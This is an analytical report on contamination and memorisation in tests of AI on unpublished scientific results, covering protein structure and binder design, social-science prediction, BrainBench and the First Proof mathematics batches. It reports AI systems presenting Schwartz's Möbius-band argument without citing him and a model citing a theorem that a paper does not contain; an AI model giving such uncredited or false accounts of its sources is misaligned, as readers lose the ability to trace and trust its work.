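CASP ensures that a target's structure is unpublished, but a very similar one may have been public for years. For example, humans have more than 500 protein kinases, enzymes that nearly all hold the molecule ATP in a similarly shaped pocket. When a laboratory solves the structure of another kinase with ATP bound, the structure is new, but anyone who knows the family could predict roughly where the ATP will be.

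The risk is greatest for ligands, the smaller molecules that bind to proteins and include most drugs. A precedent might be a related protein with the same ligand, an unrelated protein with a similar pocket, or a different ligand that shares the part that binds. A filter that removes only proteins with similar sequences will miss many such cases.

Škrinjar and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses to measure how much these precedents help. They collected 2,600 high-quality structures of proteins with ligands, all released after September 30, 2021, the training cutoff of the four systems they tested: AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and Protenix. For each structure, they searched the older archive for the most similar case. The similarity score combines how much of the pocket the two cases share with how closely the ligands match in shape, chemistry and position. They then grouped the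 new structures by similarity and calculated each system's success rate in each group. A prediction generally had to place the ligand within 2 ångströms of its true position to succeed.

All four systems did well when a close precedent existed, but their success rates fell steeply as similarity declined. They did especially poorly on ligands that appeared in their training data in only one pocket. They did somewhat better on cofactors, which are common helper molecules that bind to many different proteins. In the first version of the paper, from 2025, the researchers concluded that the systems "largely memorise" how ligands sit in their pockets.

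An average can hide this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gets 90% of new structures right when they have a close precedent and 30% when they don't. If 80% of new structures have a close precedent, its overall success rate is 78%. Its developers could publish that figure as a result on structures from after its training cutoff, but a chemist with a new kind of drug target would get a correct structure only 30% of the time.

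The slope doesn't come entirely from memory, though. Unusual ligands may also be larger or more flexible, which makes them harder for any method to place. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested for memory more directly in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*. On a computer, they changed the amino acids in the ATP-binding pocket of a kinase. In one version they removed the chemical groups that hold ATP, and in another they filled the pocket with bulky amino acids. The networks often kept putting ATP in the same place, even when there was no longer room for it. A system that had learned why ATP binds there should have changed its prediction.

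In CASP16 and a later public competition, deep learning was usually no better than classical methods at predicting RNA and DNA structures, and both failed badly when no related structure was available. For ligands, deep learning often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where there was little similar data.

In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, published on December 3, Zheng (2026) tested 12 coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on protein targets from CASP16. The agents had a fixed amount of time to predict each structure and could not use AlphaFold or any other neural network. The test had two conditions, one in which the agents could search databases of sequences and known structures and one without this access.

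| Best agent (Claude Fable 5.2) | Mean GDT_TS |
|---|---|
| With databases | 56.9 |
| Without databases | 24.1 |

When agents could use the databases, they came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a close match among known structures, but their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's on targets with no match. When the agents used standard energy calculations to choose the better of two of their own attempts, they did barely better than by guessing.

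Zheng's team concludes that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents, and it is impressive that a general-purpose program can get this far in protein folding with no specialised network. But the best score falls by more than half without the databases, so most of the accuracy seems to come from finding related proteins and adapting what is known about them, as structural biologists did for decades before AlphaFold. The CASP16 targets date from 2024, and their structures could have entered the agents' training data since then, though the low score without databases suggests that the agents could not recall many of them.

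### Survey experiments

Unpublished results suit a language model best when people would state them in words. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, vary what each group reads, and ask everyone the same question. One group might read an argument for a carbon tax while the other reads nothing, and both then rate their support for the tax. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average answers.

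Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans. Together these had 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. The researchers didn't ask GPT-4 to name the result. They described an imaginary participant to it, with details such as age and political views, showed it the text from one of the groups, and asked how that person would answer. After many such simulated answers, the prediction was

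predicted effect = average simulated answer with the text − average simulated answer without it

GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects and did as well as or better than forecasts from human volunteers. For the experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90. If the model had been recalling published results, the correlation would have been lower for these experiments.

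The unpublished experiments may simply have been easier to predict, but 0.90 is high in itself, and recall of published articles cannot explain it.

A high correlation leaves room for large errors. The correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were twice the true effect, and GPT-4 did tend to exaggerate effects. The correlation also pools very different experiments, so a forecaster can do well by knowing that some kinds of text move people a lot and others hardly at all. Someone choosing between ten versions of one public health message has to distinguish between much more similar texts. Hewitt and colleagues ran a test closer to this on 346 further effects from nine megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments for the same purpose, and GPT-4 was much less accurate.

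The volunteers were not experts in the subject, so they are a weak baseline. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues compared models with 119 experts at predicting the results of a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 therefore roughly equalled the experts, as it would if it had learned from the literature they had read. The result comes from a single experiment, and GPT-3.5's failure shows that accuracy depends heavily on the model.

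Language models that simulate participants seem to do worst at predicting when an experiment will find no effect. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024), Cui, Li and Zhou had GPT-4 act as the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Where the original researchers had found no significant effect, GPT-4 produced one 71.6% of the time. The experiments were already published, so recall could have raised the first two figures, but it can hardly have caused the third. A model trained largely on published findings may have learned that experiments usually find an effect, since journals prefer to publish those that do.

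A more recent study suggests that models can learn a lot from raw results. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on individual answers from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. These answers were the training targets, much as measured coordinates were for AlphaFold. On experiments left out of the training, the model's predicted answers matched the real distribution 26% better than before this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's. However, the held-out experiments came from the same collection, so some may closely resemble experiments used for training.

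### What registrations, preprints and talks give away

All 70 of Hewitt and colleagues' experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans and hypotheses before collecting data. Registration makes the studies more trustworthy, but a public registration can also reveal an expert's prediction, such as that people who read an argument for a tax will support the tax more. If the prediction is right, a model can get the direction of the effect from the registration without access to the result. Researchers can keep a registration private for a time, but many don't.

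One check is to score the registered hypotheses as forecasts and use them as the expert baseline. A model that predicts the direction of an effect no better than the hypotheses do could still give informative estimates of its size, because most hypotheses predict only a direction.

The result of a study with no journal article may still have appeared in a preprint, a talk, a conference programme, a grant report, a student's thesis or slides posted online. Pilot studies can also reveal a result, since teams often publish a small one and then repeat it with a larger sample. Careful testers would therefore search for the earliest public trace of each result and use that date. They should include people from the field, who know which meetings publish abstracts. Even then they can't rule out every trace, so researchers who want a clean answer set do better to collect predictions before they analyse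 their data.

### BrainBench

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) compared language models with a large group of experts. They built a benchmark called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Specialists made a second version of each of 200 abstracts, changing the result but not the background or the methods. For example, if the original reported that damage to one brain region impaired memory, the altered version might report that it improved memory. The task was to pick the real version.

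The researchers didn't ask the models to choose in words. They calculated how surprising each version was to the model, a quantity known as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where N is the number of text fragments in the abstract and p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment, given the ones before it. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer. The models averaged 81.4% correct. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, and those with the most expertise on a given question reached 66.2%.

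With 200 abstracts, the standard error on the models' score is under 3 points, so luck cannot explain their 18-point lead. Memorization could, so the team compared each abstract's perplexity with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink it. A model's perplexity on memorized text is much lower than the text's compressibility would suggest. The Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the web, clearly showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

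That check is good at finding text a model has memorized word for word, but it would probably miss a finding that appeared once in the training data in different words. Neuroscientists often post a preprint months before the journal article, and many present results at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting, which publishes abstracts in advance. The findings of a paper from early 2023 could therefore have appeared in text from 2022. The best evidence that earlier exposure doesn't explain the results is that the models whose training text ended well before the papers appeared also beat the experts.

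BrainBench also differs from real prediction because it shows the model the correct result. A forecaster who sees only the methods has to imagine the result, while a model that sees two finished abstracts has to pick the more coherent one. An altered result may clash with the wording of the conclusion or be less typical of scientific writing. When the researchers gave the models only the sentences with the altered results, without the background and methods, accuracy fell considerably. The models were therefore using information from the whole abstract, but they might have been applying scientific knowledge or judging how coherent the abstract was.

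A follow-up experiment narrows down where the ability comes from. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, tiny by current standards, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience text and hardly anything else. It did about as well as the human experts on BrainBench. Luo, Ramscar and Love then trained models on neuroscience text with the characters in reverse order (*Beyond Human-Like Processing*, 2024). Both these models and versions trained on text in the normal order did better than the experts.

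The models read papers backwards, which no expert does, so they were clearly not imitating the way an expert thinks. But everything they knew about the brain came from papers by experts. BrainBench is therefore good evidence that a model can combine more of a literature than any one specialist can remember, but weak evidence that it knows anything the literature doesn't contain.

### Predicting which research ideas will work

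Outcomes in AI research are easy to score because experiments are quick and papers report results on standard tests. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed a language model two ideas for the same problem, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety rules, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and gave it a tool for finding related papers, then tested it on 1,585 other pairs from conference papers that appeared after GPT-4.1's training cutoff.

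| Who predicts | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | All 1,585 pairs | 77% |
| OpenAI's o3, with or without paper search | All 1,585 pairs | About 50% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | Language-processing pairs that the experts also judged | 64.4% |
| Human experts (25 recruited) | The same language-processing pairs | 48.9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with paper search | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

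The most informative result may be o3's score of 50%, which is no better than chance. It was a strong model that had presumably been trained on thousands of AI papers, and it could look up more. Access to expert opinion was not enough, and the ability appeared only after training on records of which ideas had won. Those records are measurements, although researchers decided what to measure.

The comparison with experts is less secure. The percentages fit a test of 45 pairs in which the system got 29 right and the experts got 22. If the test was that small, the standard error on each score is over 7 percentage points. The experts also did no better than chance, so a system could beat them with little skill. Perhaps people can't predict which ideas will work, or perhaps short written descriptions leave out what an experienced researcher would want to know.

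Researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to the old one, so a system can score well on published pairs by guessing which idea is the paper's own instead of judging the ideas on merit. Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether their system relied on surface features such as complexity, and found no sign that it did. They also tested it on unpublished ideas, some of them from an AI system. Its accuracy on these was 63.6%, much lower than the overall 77%. The drop fits the suspicion that published pairs are easier, but the system scored a similar 64.4% on language-processing pairs, so a change of subject could also be responsible.

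No talk or preprint can have revealed the result of an idea that nobody has tried. But many new ideas in AI are small variations on old ones, so a close precedent may still exist, and a nearest-precedent baseline would be useful here too.

### Proteins that a language model designed

A model can also propose something that does not yet exist, which a laboratory can then test. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, about an earlier project on proteins for cell reprogramming, noted that scores calculated on a computer are often of limited value because it is unclear whether they carry over to the real world. OpenAI has since tested its general-purpose models in a laboratory. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 24, 2026, reports evidence of binding to five target proteins.

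The task was to design minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a larger one. Many drugs work by blocking a protein in this way. According to *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026), the targets were five human proteins: PD-L1, IL-7Rα, TrkA, VEGF-A and IL-17A. GPT-6.2 worked from the three-dimensional structure of each target. For IL-7Rα, it first suggested how two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support the fit. Specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for the designs and selected the candidates to test. The protein company Onava then made 322 of the designs and found that 35 (10.9%) bound their targets.

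More than half of the hits were for one target, IL-17A. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. The single hit for TrkA is weak evidence of how the next batch would do.

GPT-6.2 could not have looked up whether a design would bind, because nobody had made it, but it could have drawn on earlier binders for the same targets. All five targets are popular in the field. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo system had designed binders for all of them by 2024, and the specialised program RFdiffusion had done so for PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA by 2023. The scientific literature describes where binders can attach to these proteins, and public archives include structures of some working binders. A design with a new sequence might therefore have the same shape and binding site as a known binder.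 Researchers could check this by comparing each of the 35 successful designs with every published binder for the same target, and then repeating the experiment on proteins with no reported binders.

The specialised models also make it harder to tell how much of the result is due to GPT-6.2. If their filter is good enough, it could pick a few binders out of many mediocre shapes. The experiment lacked a control in which shapes from a much simpler program went through the same sequence design and filter. If 3% of those bound and 10.9% of GPT-6.2's did, the difference would be a fair estimate of what the language model added.

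For comparison, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) cites the 19% success rate in RFdiffusion's original paper, which suggests that the specialised program was still ahead. The rates are not strictly comparable, however, because the two studies shared only some targets and laboratories differ in how strong an interaction must be before they count it as binding.

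OpenAI's second experiment had much higher success rates on an easier problem, redesigning antibodies that already worked. The models wrote new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 designs bound (70%). Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibodies used as medicines, 179 (66%) still attached to their targets. Copying the original sequences unchanged would presumably have scored close to 100%, so how impressive these results are depends on how many changes the models made.

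Some of OpenAI's computational scores look even better. GPT-6.2 placed small molecules correctly in 93% of cases, against 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. An unreleased internal model met the requirements in 43.7% of tasks that involve building a protein around a given fragment, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But the models were weak at predicting a whole structure from its sequence, and oaoage reports OpenAI's warning that memorization may have affected some of the benchmarks. The 93% is an obvious score to suspect, since Runs N' Poses showed how much a familiar pocket or ligand can help. The 10.9% from the laboratory is much lower, but it is better evidence of what the models can do when the answer is not yet known.

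Anthropic had published a similar test a few months earlier. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) describes how Claude designed binders for several targets and the testing company Adaptyv made them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, or about 27%. Adaptyv runs design competitions, so it could compare Claude with human specialists. About 95% of Claude's designs could be produced in the laboratory, which matched the best rate from a competition with hundreds of expert designers. The 27% and 10.9% rates do not establish that Claude is the better designer, because the targets were different and some proteins are much easier to bind than others. Human designers working on the same targets, with the same software and number of attempts, would be a better comparison for both.

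## Unpublished research problems in mathematics

A proof of several pages is very unlikely to be right by luck, as a protein design can be, because every step has to hold. Mathematicians tend to finish a proof months before they publish it, so their proofs can serve as unpublished answers. The First Proof project has used such proofs in three batches of ten problems each. It publishes the problems and the human solutions, and since the second batch it has also published the AI solutions, referees' reports, costs and logs.

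### The first batch

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions from their own research. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that, as far as they knew, had never appeared online or in a talk. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The team posted the solutions in encrypted form about a week before releasing them on February 13, 2026.

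During that week, anyone could try any AI system on the questions, with web search and as much human help as they liked. The organisers did not grade the results. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the systems together solved at least six of the ten. But some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much a mathematician had guided the AI.

The organisers' own trials are better documented. Just before the release, they gave the questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, and judged the best answers correct or essentially correct on two of the ten. Both questions turned out to be closely related to published work. Joe Kileel's question was a variant of a theorem he had published in 2024, although the AI's proof differed from his.

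The other was Tamara Kolda's. She asked for a fast way to fit a model to a large table of data with most of its entries missing, which involves repeatedly multiplying a huge matrix by a vector. The best AI answer was faster than the solution she had encrypted because it split each multiplication into two stages, an idea she had not seen but calls obvious in hindsight. Let q be the number of known entries, n the size of the table along one dimension, and r the number of components in the model. Multiplying in one stage takes about qnr operations, while multiplying in two takes about n²r + qr. With 50,000 known entries, n = 200 and r = 10, the two-stage method reduces the count from about 100 million operations to about 900,000.

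Kolda then searched the web and found the main idea in an earlier paper, which the AI answer had not cited. Brust and Kolda (2026) adopted the technique in *Fast and Accurate CP-HIFI Tensor Decompositions*, crediting both the AI systems that led them to it and Pahikkala and Airola, who had published it first. No system could have copied Kolda's own answer, but a better one was already public. Keeping an author's answer secret therefore does not ensure that a system can't copy a different answer to the same problem.

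Part of an answer may also be public without the organisers knowing. Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of his proof on his homepage, and GPT-5.2 Pro's answer quoted it and wrongly described it as a detailed proof. The trials could also have caused a leak, since Google kept the conversations for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, even with data sharing switched off.

### Screening and grading in the second batch

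For the second batch, the organisers ran and graded the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* sets out the procedure:

1. Mathematicians submitted problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They also recorded in advance what was new in each proof and how hard it had been to find.
2. In late April, they tried the problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the companies keep no copy of the conversation.
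3. Between May 28 and June 1, the organisers gave ten of the problems to four AI systems, on servers that the organisers controlled. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.
4. Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. At least two referees read each one.

The second step removed two problems. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and an AI search found a paper from which the answer to the other followed quickly. The models solved none of the ten problems that went into the test, so those ten are harder for AI than a random sample of short lemmas would be.

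This screening had gaps. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, the mathematician Gilbert, who contributed one of about 20 candidate problems, recalls that the models used in the screening did not search the web, so they were likely to miss a precedent that they could not retrieve from training. The organisers also had to leave out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model behind three of the four systems in the final test, because OpenAI did not offer it with zero data retention.

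Referees chose from four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass. A proof with a gap needed only minor revisions if the referees would trust an expert to fix it and would not need to check the repair themselves. A correct proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however poor its citations were.

One system failed to answer one problem, which left 39 solutions to grade. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

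| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | About $1,014 |

The Princeton team reported technical faults that had corrupted part of its run, so the last row may understate what its system can do.

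Grading took a great deal of expert time. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, told Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* that one of the main findings was how hard the solutions were to check. AI graders could not yet safely replace experts. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes a proof and another criticises it. The paper reports that the critic rejected every draft of a solution to Problem 3 that the referees then passed, and accepted a proof for Problem 8 that they rejected.

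### A proof translated from a published paper

Problem 2 is about the Möbius band, the loop made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. If the strip is too short for its width, the ends will not meet. In 1977, Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. The conjecture remained unproven until Richard Schwartz published a proof in 2025.

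Schwartz contributed Problem 2, which is the same question for a material that, unlike paper, can stretch as well as bend. Triangles cover the strip, and each must distort so that its side along the strip's border gets shorter and its other two sides get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's published theorem does not apply to such strips, so a system could not answer by quoting it.

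He wrote in advance that an AI would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and translate the argument. He thought a good graduate student who knew the paper could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

Three of the four systems adapted Schwartz's argument. Its first step is to find two straight lines across the strip that end up perpendicular in space and in the same plane, without crossing, like the strokes of a T. Comparing their lengths with the strip's dimensions then gives the limit of √3. ProofCouncil's solution followed his paper line by line in places. It used his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. The UCLA system's solution used the same labels and cited two older works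 on Möbius bands, but not his paper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited Schwartz only as background for a different part of the proof. The Princeton system instead applied his theorem directly to the new strips, and the referees rejected its solution.

The organisers write that they would have treated such a solution as plagiarism if it had come from a human. All three translations passed anyway, because the mathematics was correct.

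The problem was new and its solution was unpublished, but the central argument was Schwartz's. The systems had to rework that argument for triangles that stretch, so the problem was not quite a near-duplicate. A system could have read Schwartz's proof during the test rather than remembering it from training, since ProofCouncil could search the web and the organisers' servers allowed some downloading of papers.

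Not everything in the three solutions came from him. The second half of the problem asks for strips that come arbitrarily close to the limit, and ProofCouncil built them from six triangles in a way that surprised the referees.

### Arguments that differed from the human ones

On three other problems, systems found arguments that differed from the contributors'. The most impressive was on Problem 5, which concerns an equation for a quantity that spreads like heat along a line while random noise disturbs it, with an extra push wherever the quantity is zero. The task was to decide whether the quantity's long-run behaviour can settle into more than one statistical pattern. The contributors had found the push too irregular for the classical methods. Their proof that there is at most one pattern took four to five weeks and needed specialists in two areas.

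ProofCouncil controlled the push with the stochastic sewing lemma, a known tool that the human proof also uses, but in a different way. This let it finish by a more classical route than the contributors took, and along the way it proved a slightly stronger result than theirs. All three referees called the solution essentially flawless. The other three systems failed on this problem.

Problem 3 can be stated in terms of coins. One kilogram is divided among several coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. For which values of p is there at least a probability p, however the kilogram is divided, that the coins showing heads weigh p kilograms or more? The contributors connected this to the almost 40-year-old Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture and used a partial result on it to prove the statement for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil, the AI system, missed this connection. It proved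 the statement for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and also for 2/6, 2/7, 2/8 and so on, a family that seems to be new. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. Neither solution settles the whole question.

Problem 9 was to interpret certain coefficients in algebra as counts of concrete objects. Three systems each found a different interpretation, and none matched the contributors' own. The referees found ProofCouncil's interpretation simpler than the contributors' but less natural.

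These solutions cannot be copies of the unpublished answers, although most of their ingredients were published. The referees identified a single paper behind the solution to Problem 2, but nobody has done so for any of these. A difference from the written human solution is also weaker evidence of originality than it may seem. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid said that in one case an AI had used a strategy that the mathematicians who posed the problem had thought of and found too tedious to pursue.

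### Whether success depends on earlier work

The organisers concluded that the systems did best on problems whose structure resembled published results. In Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026), Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, adds that the problems the systems failed to solve tended to be further from the literature, either in subject or in the ideas of the proof. These claims can be roughly checked against the contributors' statements and the referees' comments.

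| Problem | Closest earlier work | Human effort | Systems that passed (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Papers with a similar technique | Several days | 3 |
| 2. Möbius bands | Proof of the same limit for paper | About 4 years, on and off, for the original | 3 |
| 3. Weighted coins | Proof for p = 1/2, 1/3 and so on | Not stated | 1 |
| 4. Maps between boxes | Related technique for a different topology | About 2 weeks, part-time | 0 |
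| 5. Random heat equation | Two papers that lacked the necessary tools | 4–5 weeks | 1 |
| 6. Lattices | Little; the closest paper argues very differently | 4–5 months | 2 |
| 7. Matchings | None; the central definition is new | A few hours | 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Not stated | Not stated | 0 |
| 9. Algebraic coefficients | A simpler case, and a method from one contributor's doctoral work | Not stated | 3 |
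| 10. Operator algebras | A 2024 proof of the parallel result for groups | 2–3 weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | 0 |

Problems 1, 2 and 9 fit the organisers' view, as do the failures on Problem 4. On that problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by the contributor, Larry Guth, for essentially the theorem it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

All four systems solved Problem 7 even though its central definition was new, so the amount of earlier published work does not fully explain the results. Problem 7 was also easy, since the contributors had needed only a few hours. Problems 6 and 10 are stronger exceptions. Problem 6 had taken two mathematicians months and had little literature behind it, but two systems solved it, and ProofCouncil might have too if a technical fault had not stopped it from answering. Problem 10, like Problem 2, had a published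 model to follow, but no system passed. Two systems chose a workable approach but did not prove the central technical steps. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi that this was one of two common patterns among the unsolved problems, the other being that the systems lacked one unexpected idea.

Closeness to earlier work probably helps, but the length and difficulty of the remaining steps also matter, and ten problems are too few to separate these effects. The three systems built on GPT-5.5 Pro also tended to pass the same problems, so their passes on a problem are not independent successes. The organisers also drew their conclusion after seeing the results. A fairer test would have independent mathematicians rate each problem's closeness to the literature before any system tries it.

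People benefit from precedents too. In the first batch, Andrew Blumberg's own proof closely followed the outline of an earlier paper, and so did the best AI attempts at his question.

### The third batch

For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution (whether a solution credits the work it relies on). According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. Submitting no answer scored zero, so a system scored higher by not answering than by submitting a bad proof.

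First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and the models behind them.

| System | Models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 problems left unanswered |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

At least one system solved each of the ten problems. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. A harness does not always help, since MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra did alone. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in the test, meaning anyone can download and run it. All its solutions had major errors, and First Proof (2026) reports that the referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model in December 2025.

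The referees judged the citations adequate in only 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. These scores do not directly measure how much a system borrowed, since a solution can score well by translating a published proof and crediting it properly, or lose points for not citing a known lemma that the system rediscovered independently. But good citations let a reader see how a proof draws on earlier work. When they are missing, as in the uncredited solutions to Problem 2, only a specialist who knows the right paper would notice the borrowing.

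First Proof also states that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That implies seven for ProofCouncil and five for OpenAI's model in June, but Castelvecchi's article in *Nature* reported six for ProofCouncil. Scientific American gave "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and "four to five" for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and attributed the uncertainty to borderline verdicts.

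A more likely explanation is Problem 6, which ProofCouncil could not answer because of repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The organisers thought it would plausibly have produced an essentially flawless solution otherwise, because it had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry, so its total is four without that problem and five with it. The published verdicts give ProofCouncil six passes, so a total of seven would have to include Problem 6, for which it never submitted a solution.

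### The margin of error with ten problems

Nine out of ten is an impressive score from a small sample. The standard error used earlier in this report works poorly here, because it would give a 95% interval from 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval stays between 0 and 100%:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of problems solved, n is the number of problems, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ProofCouncil, p is 0.9 and n is 10, which gives

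(0.9 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × √(0.009 + 0.0096)) / 1.384

or about 60% to 98%. The interval for Astra's 7 out of 10 is about 40% to 89%, and for Humanize's 0 out of 10 it is 0% to about 28%.

Ten problems are therefore enough to separate ProofCouncil from Humanize, but not from Astra. ProofCouncil and Astra worked on the same ten problems, so the comparison depends on the problems that only one of them solved. Suppose ProofCouncil solved everything that Astra did and two more. If the systems were equally good, two such problems would both favour the same system half the time. At two such problems in every ten, the organisers would need about 30 problems to collect six that favoured ProofCouncil and none that favoured Astra. If the systems were equally good, all six would favour the same system only about 3% of the time.

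Progress between batches is just as uncertain. If a system solved 75% of such problems on average in both batches, its two scores out of ten would still differ by three or more about 19% of the time. The problems may also have differed in difficulty, and the scoring had changed, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two batches into one success rate.

The intervals are also valid only if the ten problems are a random sample from some larger set. At best, the problems represent short, self-contained results that mathematicians had already proved and were willing to share. They don't test choosing what to study or inventing new definitions, which the organisers consider at least as important as proving things, and they exclude problems that nobody has solved.

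ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 is enough by itself to refute the claim that language models can only return proofs they have read, unless somebody finds the same argument in an earlier paper.

Each batch can test models on unpublished answers only once. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), researchers reused the graded solutions from June to test AI proof-checkers. They had to block First Proof's website and GitHub, where the referees' reports are public, and then check which sites the AI agents had visited. The fourth batch, planned for January 2027, will need new problems, and Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician produces only a few suitable ones a year. Owners of private benchmarks can reuse their questions because they do not publish them.

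## Private answer sets and who can see them

A private benchmark can be reused only while its answers stay secret. But several people have to see each question before any model does, and most tests send the questions to a company's servers. FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024, shows where such a set can leak.

### Writing and reviewing the problems

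More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for the first version of *FrontierMath*. Most of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each answer is a large number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Other mathematicians reviewed each problem. The full set later grew to 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4.

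Questions can leak through ordinary working habits while authors are still drafting them. An author who pastes a draft into a commercial chatbot to check whether it is hard enough gives the developer a copy. Email and shared documents put copies on other companies' servers. According to the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email about the problems or use Overleaf (an online tool for writing papers) or Colab (one for running code).

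Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its makers tested each submitted question on several leading models and rejected the ones the models could answer. This kept the exam hard, but it also sent the questions to the model developers' servers before the exam was released.

Confidentiality agreements can't prevent a hidden answer from having been published elsewhere, and a private answer, or something close to it, may already be public. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. Tamara Kolda had the same experience with a problem in First Proof's first batch.

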